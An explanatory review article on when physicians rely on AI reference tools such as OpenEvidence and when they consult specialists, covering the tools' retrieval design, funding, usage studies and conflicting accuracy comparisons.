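# When physicians rely on AI decision-support tools and when they consult a specialist

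## AI reference tools and the ways to consult a specialist

An AI reference tool is a program that answers clinicians' questions in prose, usually with citations to the medical literature. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns to write by training on a very large amount of text. Generalists (physicians in family medicine, general internal medicine, hospital medicine or emergency medicine) now ask these tools many questions they used to look up in a textbook or save for a colleague, such as whether a drug is safe for a patient with failing kidneys or what to do about an unexplained low platelet count. These questions often fall in a specialist's field, so the generalist can ask the tool, ask a specialist, or do both. A mistaken answer can harm the patient, while an unnecessary specialist visit takes the patient's time and money and uses an appointment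 that someone else needed.

The main example of an AI reference tool is OpenEvidence, made by a Miami company of the same name. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that more than half of US physicians use it regularly.

### What happens to a typed question

A family physician can type a question into OpenEvidence as she would say it, such as "Can a 70-year-old man with gout and stage 4 kidney disease start allopurinol, and at what dose?" In *OpenEvidence*, a product review from the University of Toronto, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) found that the search box handles ordinary sentences, including long ones that describe a patient with several conditions and treatments.

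The program first searches its collection for guidelines, papers and reviews that together address the question, as Jack Lindeman, an OpenEvidence executive, explained in Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025). A language model then summarizes the results. Lindeman called the summary "a layer of conversational fluency" on top of the sources. The physician sees the summary, a list of linked references and a box for a follow-up question.

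Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot with no search step composes its answer from patterns learned in training, and it can confidently state a falsehood or cite a paper that does not exist, a fault known as hallucination. Retrieval gives the model real text to work from and gives the reader sources to check. The model can still misstate a passage that the search found, for instance by dropping the condition under which a dose applies, and the search can miss the paper that settles the question. *OpenEvidence* (Philip and Kurian, 2026), another review of the product, therefore goes too far in saying that the tool overcomes hallucination through retrieval. A physician can catch a misquoted passage by opening the links, but may check every citation without learning that a paper is missing.

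The search results depend on what the company has licensed. Under a 2025 agreement, the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* supplies everything its journals have published since 1990 (OpenEvidence, 2025). Martyniuk and McNeil list further deals with the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (which writes widely used cancer guidelines), Wiley and Cochrane. Public sources such as the PubMed index and the US Food and Drug Administration fill some of the gaps. PubMed mostly holds abstracts, so the tool may have little more than the abstract for articles in journals outside these agreements. Nobody outside the company seems to know exactly what the search covers. Hoy (2026), answering for the Mayo Clinic's library in *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*, calls the extent of the searched content "unclear", even though a Mayo program helped to launch the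 tool.

An AI reference tool can answer the same question differently on different days. Using the same account, Martyniuk and McNeil twice asked DeepConsult, a mode of OpenEvidence that writes longer reports, about cervical screening guidelines for patients aged 18 to 30. The report cited 13 references on 15 April 2026 and 23 on 13 May. American sources made up 12 of the 13 and 19 of the 23, and the reviewers note that Canadian users have to tell the tool they are Canadian to get answers that suit their setting. This was a single question, and a longer reference list doesn't necessarily mean different advice. Still, two colleagues who consult the tool about the same patient can't assume they have read the same answer.

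OpenEvidence has changed quickly during 2026. In July, the company added a feature that grades the cited literature as the answer appears (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The feature uses GRADE, a standard scale for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Because the grade applies only to the studies, a summary can still misreport a highly rated trial. In September, the company released three new models, free to US clinicians, and its Darwin model correctly answered every question on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

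Since December, any US hospital or practice has been able to connect OpenEvidence to its electronic health record system for free, according to Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. This is the change that matters most for the choice between tool and specialist. The connection lets the tool draw on the patient's chart, for example several years of blood pressure readings, instead of only what the physician types or uploads. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system that had the connection early, more than 60% of queries used chart data six months after launch, according to an OpenEvidence figure reported by Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*.

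### Who may use it, and who pays

OpenEvidence is free to health professionals in the United States who verify their identity. Most do so with a National Provider Identifier, a number the US government issues to clinicians. The library at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, lists physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, registered nurses, pharmacists and dentists among those who qualify this way; medical students upload proof of enrolment. Martyniuk and McNeil add that Canadian professionals and students can also register.

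Librarians disagree about whether people without an account can search. Hoy wrote in March 2026 that they cannot, while Martyniuk and McNeil describe a limited browser version with a weekly cap on queries. Martyniuk and McNeil's review is probably more reliable, because it is more recent and shows the screen that an unverified visitor sees.

Physicians in Britain and the European Union lost access to OpenEvidence in April 2026. The company cited regulatory uncertainty over AI systems, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. In September, Landi (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI* that OpenEvidence had announced a project with the AI company Anthropic to reach physicians in poorer countries of Africa and Asia.

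Advertising funds OpenEvidence. Drug and device makers buy short video ads matched to doctors' searches, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. The ads play during the few seconds a search takes. Chief executive Daniel Nadler says in MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) that "once the answer is generated, the ad disappears". The company's privacy policy allows it to collect data on the topics clinicians look up and tailor ads to their specialties and interests. By early 2026, revenue was running at more than $100 million a year. One of the company's investors told MedCity News that the ads let drugmakers reach physicians at the moment of the search, when intent is high.

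OpenEvidence (2024) promises in its advertising policy that advertisers cannot influence its answers, and describes the systems that produce answers and ads as "fully unconnected". This promise rests on the company's word and covers only the text of the answers. A physician may still watch an ad for one drug seconds before reading a comparison of three. Experiments could test whether this changes how much physicians trust the tool.

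The company also markets the product somewhat differently from how it describes it in its terms of use. Martyniuk and McNeil quote the marketing, in which the company promises doctors help with "high-stakes decisions" while caring for a patient. Philip and Kurian quote the terms, under which OpenEvidence offers no medical advice, diagnosis or treatment.

### The rival tools

UpToDate is a reference work written and reviewed by physicians. UpToDate Expert AI, which Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced for selected institutional customers, answers questions using only that work and shows the assumptions and reasoning steps behind each answer. ChatGPT for Clinicians gives US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists free medical search with citations once they verify their licences (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*). General chatbots, such as the ordinary versions of ChatGPT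 and Google's Gemini, are open to anyone and draw on both medical and non-medical text.

These products differ most in who is responsible for the text. An UpToDate article lists its authors and discloses their financial interests, while an OpenEvidence answer has no author. In Martyniuk and McNeil's comparison, UpToDate's article on cervical screening cited 74 references. UpToDate also refuses pharmaceutical ads, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*. It charges for access instead, at $579 a year according to Martyniuk and McNeil.

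### Three ways to reach a specialist

A generalist can consult a specialist in three ways. A curbside consultation is an informal question to a colleague who neither examines the patient nor writes in the record. An e-consult is a written question to a specialist, who answers from the record without seeing the patient. A referral sends the patient to see the specialist.

| Route | What the specialist has to go on | Usual wait for an answer | Record left behind |
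|---|---|---|---|
| Curbside consultation | The generalist's own summary, by phone, by text or in the corridor | Minutes to hours | None from the specialist; the generalist may note the advice |
| E-consult | The written question and the patient's record | Hours to a few working days | The question and the reply |
| Referral | The patient in person, plus the record | Often weeks or months for an outpatient; often within a day in hospital | The specialist's own note, with findings and a plan |

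A curbside consultation, like a typed question to an AI tool, includes only the details the generalist thought worth mentioning, and a generalist outside her own field may not know which ones matter. A good specialist makes up for some of this by asking questions, such as whether the patient has lost weight, what his potassium was last spring, or whether anyone else in the house is ill. In an e-consult, the specialist can also open the chart and notice what the question left out. If the chart is not enough, the specialist may reply that the patient needs to come in, so an e-consult sometimes turns into a referral a few days later.

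An AI tool connected to a hospital's records has much the same information as a specialist who answers an e-consult, and it answers in seconds. A specialist's remaining advantage comes mostly from seeing the patient in person, which can reveal things nobody has recorded. A dermatologist can feel whether a lump is fixed to the tissue beneath it, and a neurologist can watch the patient walk. If the generalist did not test and record the patient's reflexes, neither the tool nor an e-consultant can tell from the chart whether they are normal.

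Many questions also end in a procedure, such as a biopsy or an endoscopy, that a specialist has to perform whatever the tool's answer. Much of what specialists learn from experience doesn't reach the journals. A rheumatologist who has followed several hundred people with lupus, for example, has seen which of them did badly on a treatment that seemed right, and has seen patients whom trials exclude because they are too old or have too many other diseases.

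Lastly, a specialist can share the responsibility. After a referral, the specialist usually follows the patient for at least part of the illness, adjusts the plan when it fails and takes the call when something goes wrong. A curbside colleague takes on much less of this responsibility, and a physician who acts on an AI tool's answer bears it alone.

### Measuring trust in the answers

Whether a generalist can safely rely on the tool's answer without consulting a specialist depends on how often the tool is right and how well she can tell right answers from wrong ones. Two rates describe that ability. The overtrust rate is the share of wrong answers she acts on, and the undertrust rate is the share of right answers she rejects.

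Take a physician who puts 100 questions to a tool and gets 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

| | She acts on it | She rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Her undertrust rate is 5/85, or about 6%, and her overtrust rate is 12/15, or 80%. She accepted 92 answers in all, but that total alone is a poor measure of her judgement. A colleague who also accepted 92 might have accepted all 85 right answers and only 7 wrong ones, for an undertrust rate of zero and an overtrust rate of 47%. Someone who accepted 92 at random would on average have accepted about 78 right answers and 14 wrong ones, which is close to her 80 and 12.

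Her checking looks even less useful when compared with accepting every answer. She would then have handled 85 answers correctly, but with her checks she handled 83 correctly, by accepting 80 right answers and rejecting 3 wrong ones. The checks could still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. They stopped 3 wrong answers but also led her to reject 5 right ones. If she reaches a good plan each time she rejects a wrong answer, the checks reduce harm overall when acting on a wrong answer does more than 5/3 as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is surely true for a chemotherapy dose, but it may not be for a choice between two similar skin creams.

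Overtrust is also hard to measure in ordinary practice, because somebody has to know which answers were wrong, and good tools give few wrong answers. Even in the example, the sample is only 15, so the 95% confidence interval around the 80% (12 out of 15) runs from roughly 52% to 96%. Researchers therefore often use vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients, and deliberately include wrong advice in some of them.

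One possible cause of overtrust is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of searching for information oneself, even when the advice is wrong. Overtrust can also happen without automation bias. For example, a physician may read the cited trial carefully, miss that it excluded patients like hers, and act on a wrong answer.

Calibration is how well stated or felt confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Suppose the physician in the table felt 95% sure each time she accepted an answer. She would expect about 87 of those 92 answers to be right, but only 80 were, so she was overconfident by about eight percentage points. The same test applies to a tool that states its confidence in each answer. A tool that marked all 100 answers "85% certain" would be perfectly calibrated, but the physician could not tell from those ratings which 15 to take to a specialist.

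## What physicians ask AI and when they call a specialist

The best evidence on what physicians ask an AI reference tool comes from OpenEvidence's own records. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis of them in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the analysis covers about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians asked between January 2024 and June 2026. Physicians made up 58.4% of these clinicians and asked 63.5% of the questions, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), a summary of the study for Austrian doctors. The other clinicians included nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists.

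The number of people using OpenEvidence grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the average user went from 18 questions a month to nearly 40. About 90% of the people who used the tool in one month used it again the next, writes Jean Gabriel Jeannot (2026), who runs a Swiss website on medical AI. Physicians averaged 37.1 questions in each month they used the tool, or fewer than two per working day. They evidently don't ask about every patient, though the average could include a small group who ask constantly.

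### What the questions were about

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that researchers used a large language model to classify 38.8 million questions by purpose and topic. Just over half concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information for 14.1% and diagnosis for 13.9%. Jeannot points out that most published tests of these tools use diagnostic cases or exam questions, so researchers have tested treatment and management questions, the most common kind, the least.

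Oncologists, haematologists, internists and family physicians used OpenEvidence more than would be expected from their numbers. Ophthalmologists, orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists used it much less. A likely explanation is that a written summary of the literature helps with choosing a drug, but not much with operating on a knee or reading a scan.

Physicians might otherwise have taken many of the questions to a specialist. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the clinician's own field. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that physicians often use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

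Emergency medicine had the highest share of questions outside its own field, at 88%, but that figure is hard to interpret. Emergency physicians routinely treat strokes, although a question about a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke is also a neurology question. If the classification put such questions under neurology, 88% overstates how often emergency physicians go beyond what they know. The lowest share is more informative, since even in that specialty about a third of the questions were about another field.

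Younger physicians used the tool most relative to their numbers. The share of use by physicians within ten years of graduation was 2.54 times their share of the workforce. For residents and fellows, who are still in specialist training, it was 1.84 times. Gesund.at reports that the researchers suspect this is because younger physicians are more at ease with digital tools and because the way physicians acquire knowledge is changing. A third plausible cause is that less experienced physicians have more to look up. An editorial in the same journal raised the question of whether ready-made summaries cut short the effort by which young physicians learn to reason.

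Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot notes that the JAMA Network itself licenses content to the company. OpenEvidence benefits from large usage figures, and outsiders have no obvious way to check them. The study did not measure the answers' accuracy or their effect on patients.

The more serious gap for studying how physicians choose between the tool and a specialist is that the records end with the tool's answer. If a family physician asks which blood thinner is safe in pregnancy, the records don't show whether she then writes the prescription or phones a haematologist. They also don't show whether she was checking advice a haematologist had just given her.

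### How far the tool replaces a colleague

Without the tool, a physician might have phoned a specialist, opened UpToDate or left the question unanswered. *Disruptive Innovation*, an interview study, reports that when a US Veterans Affairs health system introduced e-consults, primary care providers sent them in place of hallway conversations, but also in situations where they might not have asked a specialist before. A free tool that answers in seconds probably prompts even more new questions, so most of the 271 million questions can't have replaced calls to specialists.

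Clinicians asked AI some questions instead of searching another reference work. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 70 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who look after inpatients at one large teaching hospital in Atlanta. In August and September 2025, 54 replied, and 36 of those used AI in their clinical work. OpenEvidence was the main tool for 28 of them and ChatGPT for 4, although the hospital had endorsed neither.

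The 18 hospitalists who did not use AI could select several reasons. Fourteen preferred other resources such as PubMed, 7 doubted its accuracy, and only 2 preferred to consult another provider. This is a very small group, and the question was about why they avoided AI, so their answers are weak evidence of how often they or the AI users call colleagues.

Physicians often look a question up before asking a colleague. *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026) surveyed internists and infectious disease specialists at a US teaching hospital about curbside consultations. The internists said they reviewed the relevant resources before approaching a specialist, but the specialists thought this happened less reliably. Only 90 of 398 people answered the survey, and people tend to overrate their own diligence, but looking things up first seems natural. An AI tool fits easily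 into that first step, where it may settle the question or help the physician ask the specialist a better one.

An AI tool can lead to a specialist consultation and improve it. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) describes a US family physician whose practice has an AI tool that reads electrocardiograms. She takes the tool's result and the patient's symptoms to a cardiologist and asks how to proceed.

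In the same interviews, a Dutch general practitioner gave the clearest account of a tool replacing a specialist. Before, he would have phoned a colleague at the nearby hospital, or sent a written question and waited a couple of days for the reply. "And now I can get to my suggestions straight away," he said. Super and colleagues interviewed 15 primary care physicians, 8 Dutch and 7 American, between February and June 2025. They recruited only physicians who already used such tools, and a third had an IT role or special knowledge of IT. The interviews therefore show that some physicians use the tool instead of calling a specialist, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

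### Why physicians ask the tool

Speed is the reason physicians give most readily for using AI, but how much time it saves depends on how quickly they can reach a specialist. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* (Peeters, Muris and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,183 e-consults that Dutch general practitioners sent to six departments of one hospital between 2019 and 2023. Half of the replies came within about one working day, and 96.4% within five. The general practitioners could not ask follow-up questions through the service, whereas a physician can ask an AI tool another question immediately. A phone call is faster than an e-consult, but Peeters and colleagues note that the call comes at a bad moment, the right specialist is hard to reach, and whoever answers may not have the patient's information to hand.

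AI's speed advantage can disappear when colleagues know each other and share a messaging system. One American family physician, explaining to Super and colleagues why he didn't need AI to write his messages, said that a message to another provider takes him 15 to 30 seconds and that the reply is probably just as quick. His remark suggests that a specialist who answers texts can compete with a chatbot on speed, at least for short questions during working hours.

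Working alone can make physicians more inclined to ask AI. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 physicians in Germany who were training as general practitioners. One said that in hospital "you just call the senior physician", but that in a practice, with nobody senior at hand, they were more inclined to ask AI. Seven of the 17 thought that isolation and the breadth of general practice made AI more useful but also made it more tempting to accept an answer uncritically. One trainee, who called general practitioners "lone wolves", attributed this temptation to having no colleague to discuss the answer with.

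Press accounts from rural America are consistent with this pattern. The Miami Herald article, first published in the *New York Times*, describes Ben Long, a physician in Corinth, Mississippi, who considers himself an AI skeptic. He began by asking OpenEvidence factual questions and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner". The article also pictures Barbara Creighton, who often treats complex cases at a hospital in Fairbanks, Alaska. Journalists pick memorable physicians, so these two can't be taken as representative of rural doctors. Long's account is still useful because it shows that a physician who starts by asking about drug facts may later bring the tool open-ended problems he used to discuss with a person.

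Physicians surrounded by specialists also use OpenEvidence heavily, so isolation can't be the whole explanation. By 2025, a third of the 9,000 doctors at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, used it regularly. Nicholas Gavin, an emergency physician there, recalled a night shift when a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms. The resident and two medical students working with him opened the app within seconds, although an experienced physician was on the same shift.

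Factual questions suit AI because the answer is the same whoever gives it. Of the 36 AI users in Atlanta, 32 asked what Bagla and colleagues called miscellaneous questions, such as which rare side effects a drug has or what can cause a false positive on a urine drug test. AI was used by 31 to list possible diagnoses and by the same number to choose tests or treatments. These figures count people who ever used AI for a task, so a hospitalist who asks about a diagnosis once a month and about a drug every day counts once under each heading. They therefore don't conflict with the much smaller share of diagnostic questions in the OpenEvidence records.

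An AI tool also spares the physician the awkwardness of asking a colleague a basic question or calling one at two in the morning. This reason for using AI is plausible but mostly inferred. Embarrassment is not among the ten themes that Super and colleagues drew from their interviews, and the only support is indirect, from research on how physicians react to being asked. In *Education Research*, a US interview study, physicians said that a good consult poses a specific question and follows some initial work by the person asking. In a survey, *The prevalence, reasons and attitudes for the practice of informal medicine*, 56% of physicians gave high weight to their personal relationship with whoever was asking for informal advice. A generalist who is new to the hospital or can't yet state her question precisely risks embarrassment by calling a specialist, but she can still use an AI tool.

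### Why physicians still call a colleague

Physicians often consult each other. In the same survey on informal medicine, 95% said they had asked other physicians for informal advice. In *In AI we trust?* (2026), Peterson, an internist at the University of North Carolina, asks why they do so when guidelines, reference works and millions of papers are easily available online. Peterson concludes that they are looking less for information than for experience, reassurance and someone's assessment of the patient in front of them. On this view, a faster source of information will change how efficiently physicians read but have little effect on their habit of calling specialists.

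What Dutch general practitioners asked specialists partly supports him. Peeters and colleagues sorted the 2,457 questions in their e-consults by type.

| What the general practitioner asked about | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Whether the specialist should see the patient | 21.6% |
| General advice | 20.3% |
| Drug treatment | 18.1% |
| Which tests to do | 17.8% |
| Diagnosis | 15.3% |
| Other people to involve | 3.1% |
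| Prognosis | 2.5% |
| Guidelines | 0.9% |
| Heredity | 0.5% |

Only 22 of the 2,457 questions were about guidelines, the kind of text an AI tool can find and summarize best. The most common question was whether the patient needed to come in. Answering it requires a judgement about that patient, and often about a service that only the specialist can provide. Some of the drug questions may well have been factual. These e-consults were sent before most physicians had an AI tool, so they can't show which questions general practitioners have since stopped sending.

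One of Peterson's own observations weakens his argument. He notes that physicians leave available knowledge outside their field unused partly because finding it takes time. A tool that cuts the search to a few seconds removes that obstacle. Some calls to specialists must have been requests for information the caller could have found with a spare hour. The Dutch practitioner who stopped phoning the hospital seems to have been making such calls.

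Peterson's other explanations hold up better, especially responsibility. He writes that some teams already know what to do and are doing it, but ask a specialist to "weigh in" because the specialist's agreement protects them. The physicians interviewed for *Education Research* likewise said that attendings, the senior physicians in charge of a patient's care, call consults to reduce liability. One American family physician told Super and colleagues that he would much rather tell a patient's lawyer that a treatment came from a textbook than from ChatGPT. Courts may or may not share his view of the legal risk, but it already influences what he does.

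In Gwiazdon and Stead's survey, 61.6% of the internists and 73.9% of the infectious disease specialists said that informal "curbside" recommendations often end up in the medical record. A physician's informal advice may therefore appear in a chart next to a plan for a patient that physician has never met.

Physicians seem to take reassurance from whichever colleague or tool they can reach, so it can't be counted simply as a reason to call a person. Peterson remembers night shifts as a resident when he had read the guidelines and still wanted to talk to another physician who had been responsible for a similar case. Nine of the 17 German trainees, however, used AI to confirm an assessment they had already made, which Dreher and colleagues describe as reassurance from the AI in place of the supervising physician. This reassurance is weaker, since the tool has never treated anyone and faces no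 consequences if it is wrong, but a trainee alone in a practice may find it enough to continue the consultation.

Physicians also call specialists about procedures. Peterson describes teams who think a patient is probably not a candidate for surgery but want the surgeon to be the one who declines. Some hospitals require a consultation for certain conditions, such as a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*, however much the treating physician knows. A hospitalist with 30 patients may be able to manage most of their problems but lack the time. A consultant takes on some of that work by examining the patient, writing a plan and following it up, while an AI tool only saves the hospitalist the reading.

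Physicians turn to both specialists and AI when a case is unusual. Peterson argues that physicians want a specialist because guidelines may not fit the patient and are too coarse for complicated cases. In a Wolters Kluwer survey, reported by eMarketer in 2025, many physicians hesitated to rely on AI for critical decisions, such as whether a treatment suited a patient's unique situation. But one Dutch practitioner told Super and colleagues that he used a language model when he had no idea what was wrong with a 60-year-old woman. She was so ill that he had already decided to send her to hospital. With her consent, he described her symptoms to the model, which suggested a rare disease, and he later found the diagnosis confirmed in his guidebook. The model helped him understand the case but played no part in his decision to send her to specialists.

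### Where physicians draw the line

The best-documented threshold is familiarity, and the evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have a degree in medical care but are not doctors, so their habits may differ from those of US generalists. Their record system had a button called AI Consult, which sent the details of the visit to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and returned advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. Clinicians pressed the button in 21.7% of these visits, and the monthly share rose from 4% to 47%.

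The researchers also followed the course of a visit with clinicians at three clinics and drew up a map of their decisions:

1. After taking the history, the clinician decides whether to use AI Consult at all. If the case looks familiar, she may skip it.
2. If she uses it, she chooses the kind of answer she wants, usually between a full analysis and a short summary. By the end of the period nearly everyone chose the summary.
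3. She reads the advice and decides, from her own knowledge and experience, whether to follow it.
4. If she has ordered a test or a scan, she decides whether to ask the tool about the result.
5. She then either adopts the tool's plan or makes her own. Clinicians who felt sure after the third step skipped the last two.

Of the staff interviewed, 18 relied on the tool across many tasks, 10 used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision, and 6 used it only for complex or ambiguous cases. Thirteen said it reduced the time they spent seeking second opinions from colleagues. One clinician recalled that staff used to go "from room to room to consult a colleague". These colleagues were probably other generalists, so this is evidence that AI replaces a second opinion, but only weak evidence that it replaces a specialist.

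Familiarity is an imperfect guide because a case can look familiar and be something else. A clinician who mistakes a lung clot for another chest infection has no reason to consult the AI tool. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will not use a tool that runs only on request, and Penda designed the next version with this in mind. The same problem affects calls to specialists, since a physician must first notice that a case is beyond her expertise.

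The map also omits the decision to call a specialist. In it, a clinician who distrusts the tool's plan falls back on her own plan. Whether to consult a specialist after using the tool is the most important decision for a generalist with a question outside her field, yet researchers have described it least.

Super and colleagues conclude that some of their interviewees used AI as an informal substitute for a specialist "when questions were perceived as low risk". This is the closest thing to a stated rule for choosing between the two, but it is the researchers' summary of a few accounts from a group of 15, and it sets no boundary between low and high risk. A physician might call a question low risk because a mistake would do little harm, because a mistake is unlikely, or because she would notice it in time to correct it. These reasons lead to different choices, since a mistake such as a wrong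 dose of a blood thinner may be unlikely and still do great harm.

Older interviews on depression care suggest that high stakes and uncertainty together prompt physicians to consult a specialist. A primary care physician quoted in *Physician attitude toward depression care interventions*, from 2008, said they could page a psychiatrist about somebody "that we're really concerned about" when the team did not know what to do. Few of the physicians in that study who had such access used it, and those without it did not want it. Easy access does not by itself lead physicians to call a specialist, which is a reason to doubt that they use AI tools simply because they cannot reach one.

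There is a clearer rule for choosing among the ways to consult a specialist. A US veterans' provider defined an e-consult as a question for a specialist "that could be safely answered by a chart review", according to *Disruptive Innovation*. No study described here shows that physicians apply the same rule to AI tools that can read the chart.

Other thresholds are inferences too. Nobody has watched physicians through a series of real cases to see whether they turn to a specialist once the tool's answer conflicts with their own view, or once the harm from a mistake passes a certain level, though both seem reasonable. The hospitalist survey can't show this either. Most of the AI users in Atlanta chose "rarely" for most tasks, which meant up to 25% of the time, but the survey did not specify whether that was 25% of all patients or only of those for whom the task arose. A hospitalist who used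 AI for every baffling case could have answered "rarely" if she had few such cases. Bagla and colleagues also did not ask which cases prompted the use.

The Dutch e-consult service shows how researchers could find out whether an AI tool changes physicians' decisions to call a specialist. Its request form required general practitioners to state whether they would have referred the patient without an e-consult. Peeters and colleagues then checked which patients the hospital saw within six months. The practitioners would have referred 1,469 of the 2,183 patients, but the hospital did not see 803 of those. It did see 264 of the 714 they had not planned to refer. The result differed from the practitioner's plan in 49% of cases, though some patients may have recovered or worsened regardless of the specialist's advice. An AI tool could show a sample of its users a similar question before giving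 its answer: "If this tool were unavailable, would you call a specialist about this patient?"

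## How accurate the answers are, by type of question

In the summer of 2026, two research teams compared OpenEvidence with the leading general chatbots. A team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that the chatbots gave better answers, while a team led from the University of California, San Francisco, found that OpenEvidence did. How often the answers are wrong matters more to a generalist than which tool ranks higher, but there is less evidence on it.

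### Two comparisons with opposite results

The NYU team reported its first results in a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The team tested five systems on 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. HealthBench's scoring rules reward answers for being complete, clear and attentive to context as well as accurate. The researchers typed the questions into OpenEvidence in September 2025 and into UpToDate Expert AI that November. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

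| System | MedQA questions answered correctly | Mean HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

On MedQA, the difference between OpenEvidence and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily be due to chance. The gaps on HealthBench were much wider. As a group, the general models beat the two clinical tools on completeness, communication and awareness of context, but the team reported no such difference in accuracy. This suggests that a physician using a clinical tool in late 2025 was more likely to get an incomplete answer than a false one.

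*Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), this version used newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and a panel of three AI models as graders. The MedQA scores of OpenEvidence and UpToDate were the same in both versions, so the team probably reused the clinical tools' answers from autumn 2025 and compared them with those of the newer general models.

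Peer reviewers objected that the general models' training data might have included the benchmark questions and answers, so the team added 100 real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a pool of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had produced it. The general models again scored higher. Two outside researchers, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that this was the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi added that such ratings favour fluent, conversational answers.

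OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It alleged that the authors had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that they published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. In the preprint, he had disclosed consulting for Google, which makes Gemini. These interests are a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but they don't show that any score is wrong.

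OpenEvidence's complaint about MedQA has more substance, because a model that has already seen the answers gets credit for remembering them. But the company has been inconsistent about this. In September it advertised its own Darwin model's perfect MedQA score and presented the test as fully independent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. UpToDate made a better objection, that outsiders can't reproduce the part with real queries, because the researchers published their scoring rules and some sample questions but not all 100.

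In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, the San Francisco team of Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, and called the set Real-POCQi. Practising physicians then compared pairs of answers on topics in their own specialty, again without knowing which system had written each answer.

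| | NYU Langone, real queries | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | An institution's ChatGPT account | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Graders matched to the topic | Not as far as is known | Yes, across 30 specialties |
| Method | Each answer scored alone on a four-point scale | Two answers compared side by side |
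| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Better rated | The general models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues' main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was +24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

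When graders compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated about 40% equal. Both answers in a pair may have been right, or both wrong, so a physician can't use these figures to work out how many of the answers she gets will be mistaken.

### Why the results differ

Each team took its real queries from users of one of the products being compared. Physicians may take questions about the literature to OpenEvidence and other work to ChatGPT, so each product may have had an advantage on its own users' questions. Feng and colleagues suggest this themselves.

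The source of the questions can't fully explain the difference in results, because both teams also used HealthBench. In the NYU preprint, OpenEvidence had the lowest HealthBench score of the five systems. In the San Francisco study, physicians comparing answers to 187 HealthBench questions preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy, with a win difference of +14.1 points. The two teams sampled different questions, but a reversal that large probably has more to do with how they graded the answers or which systems they tested.

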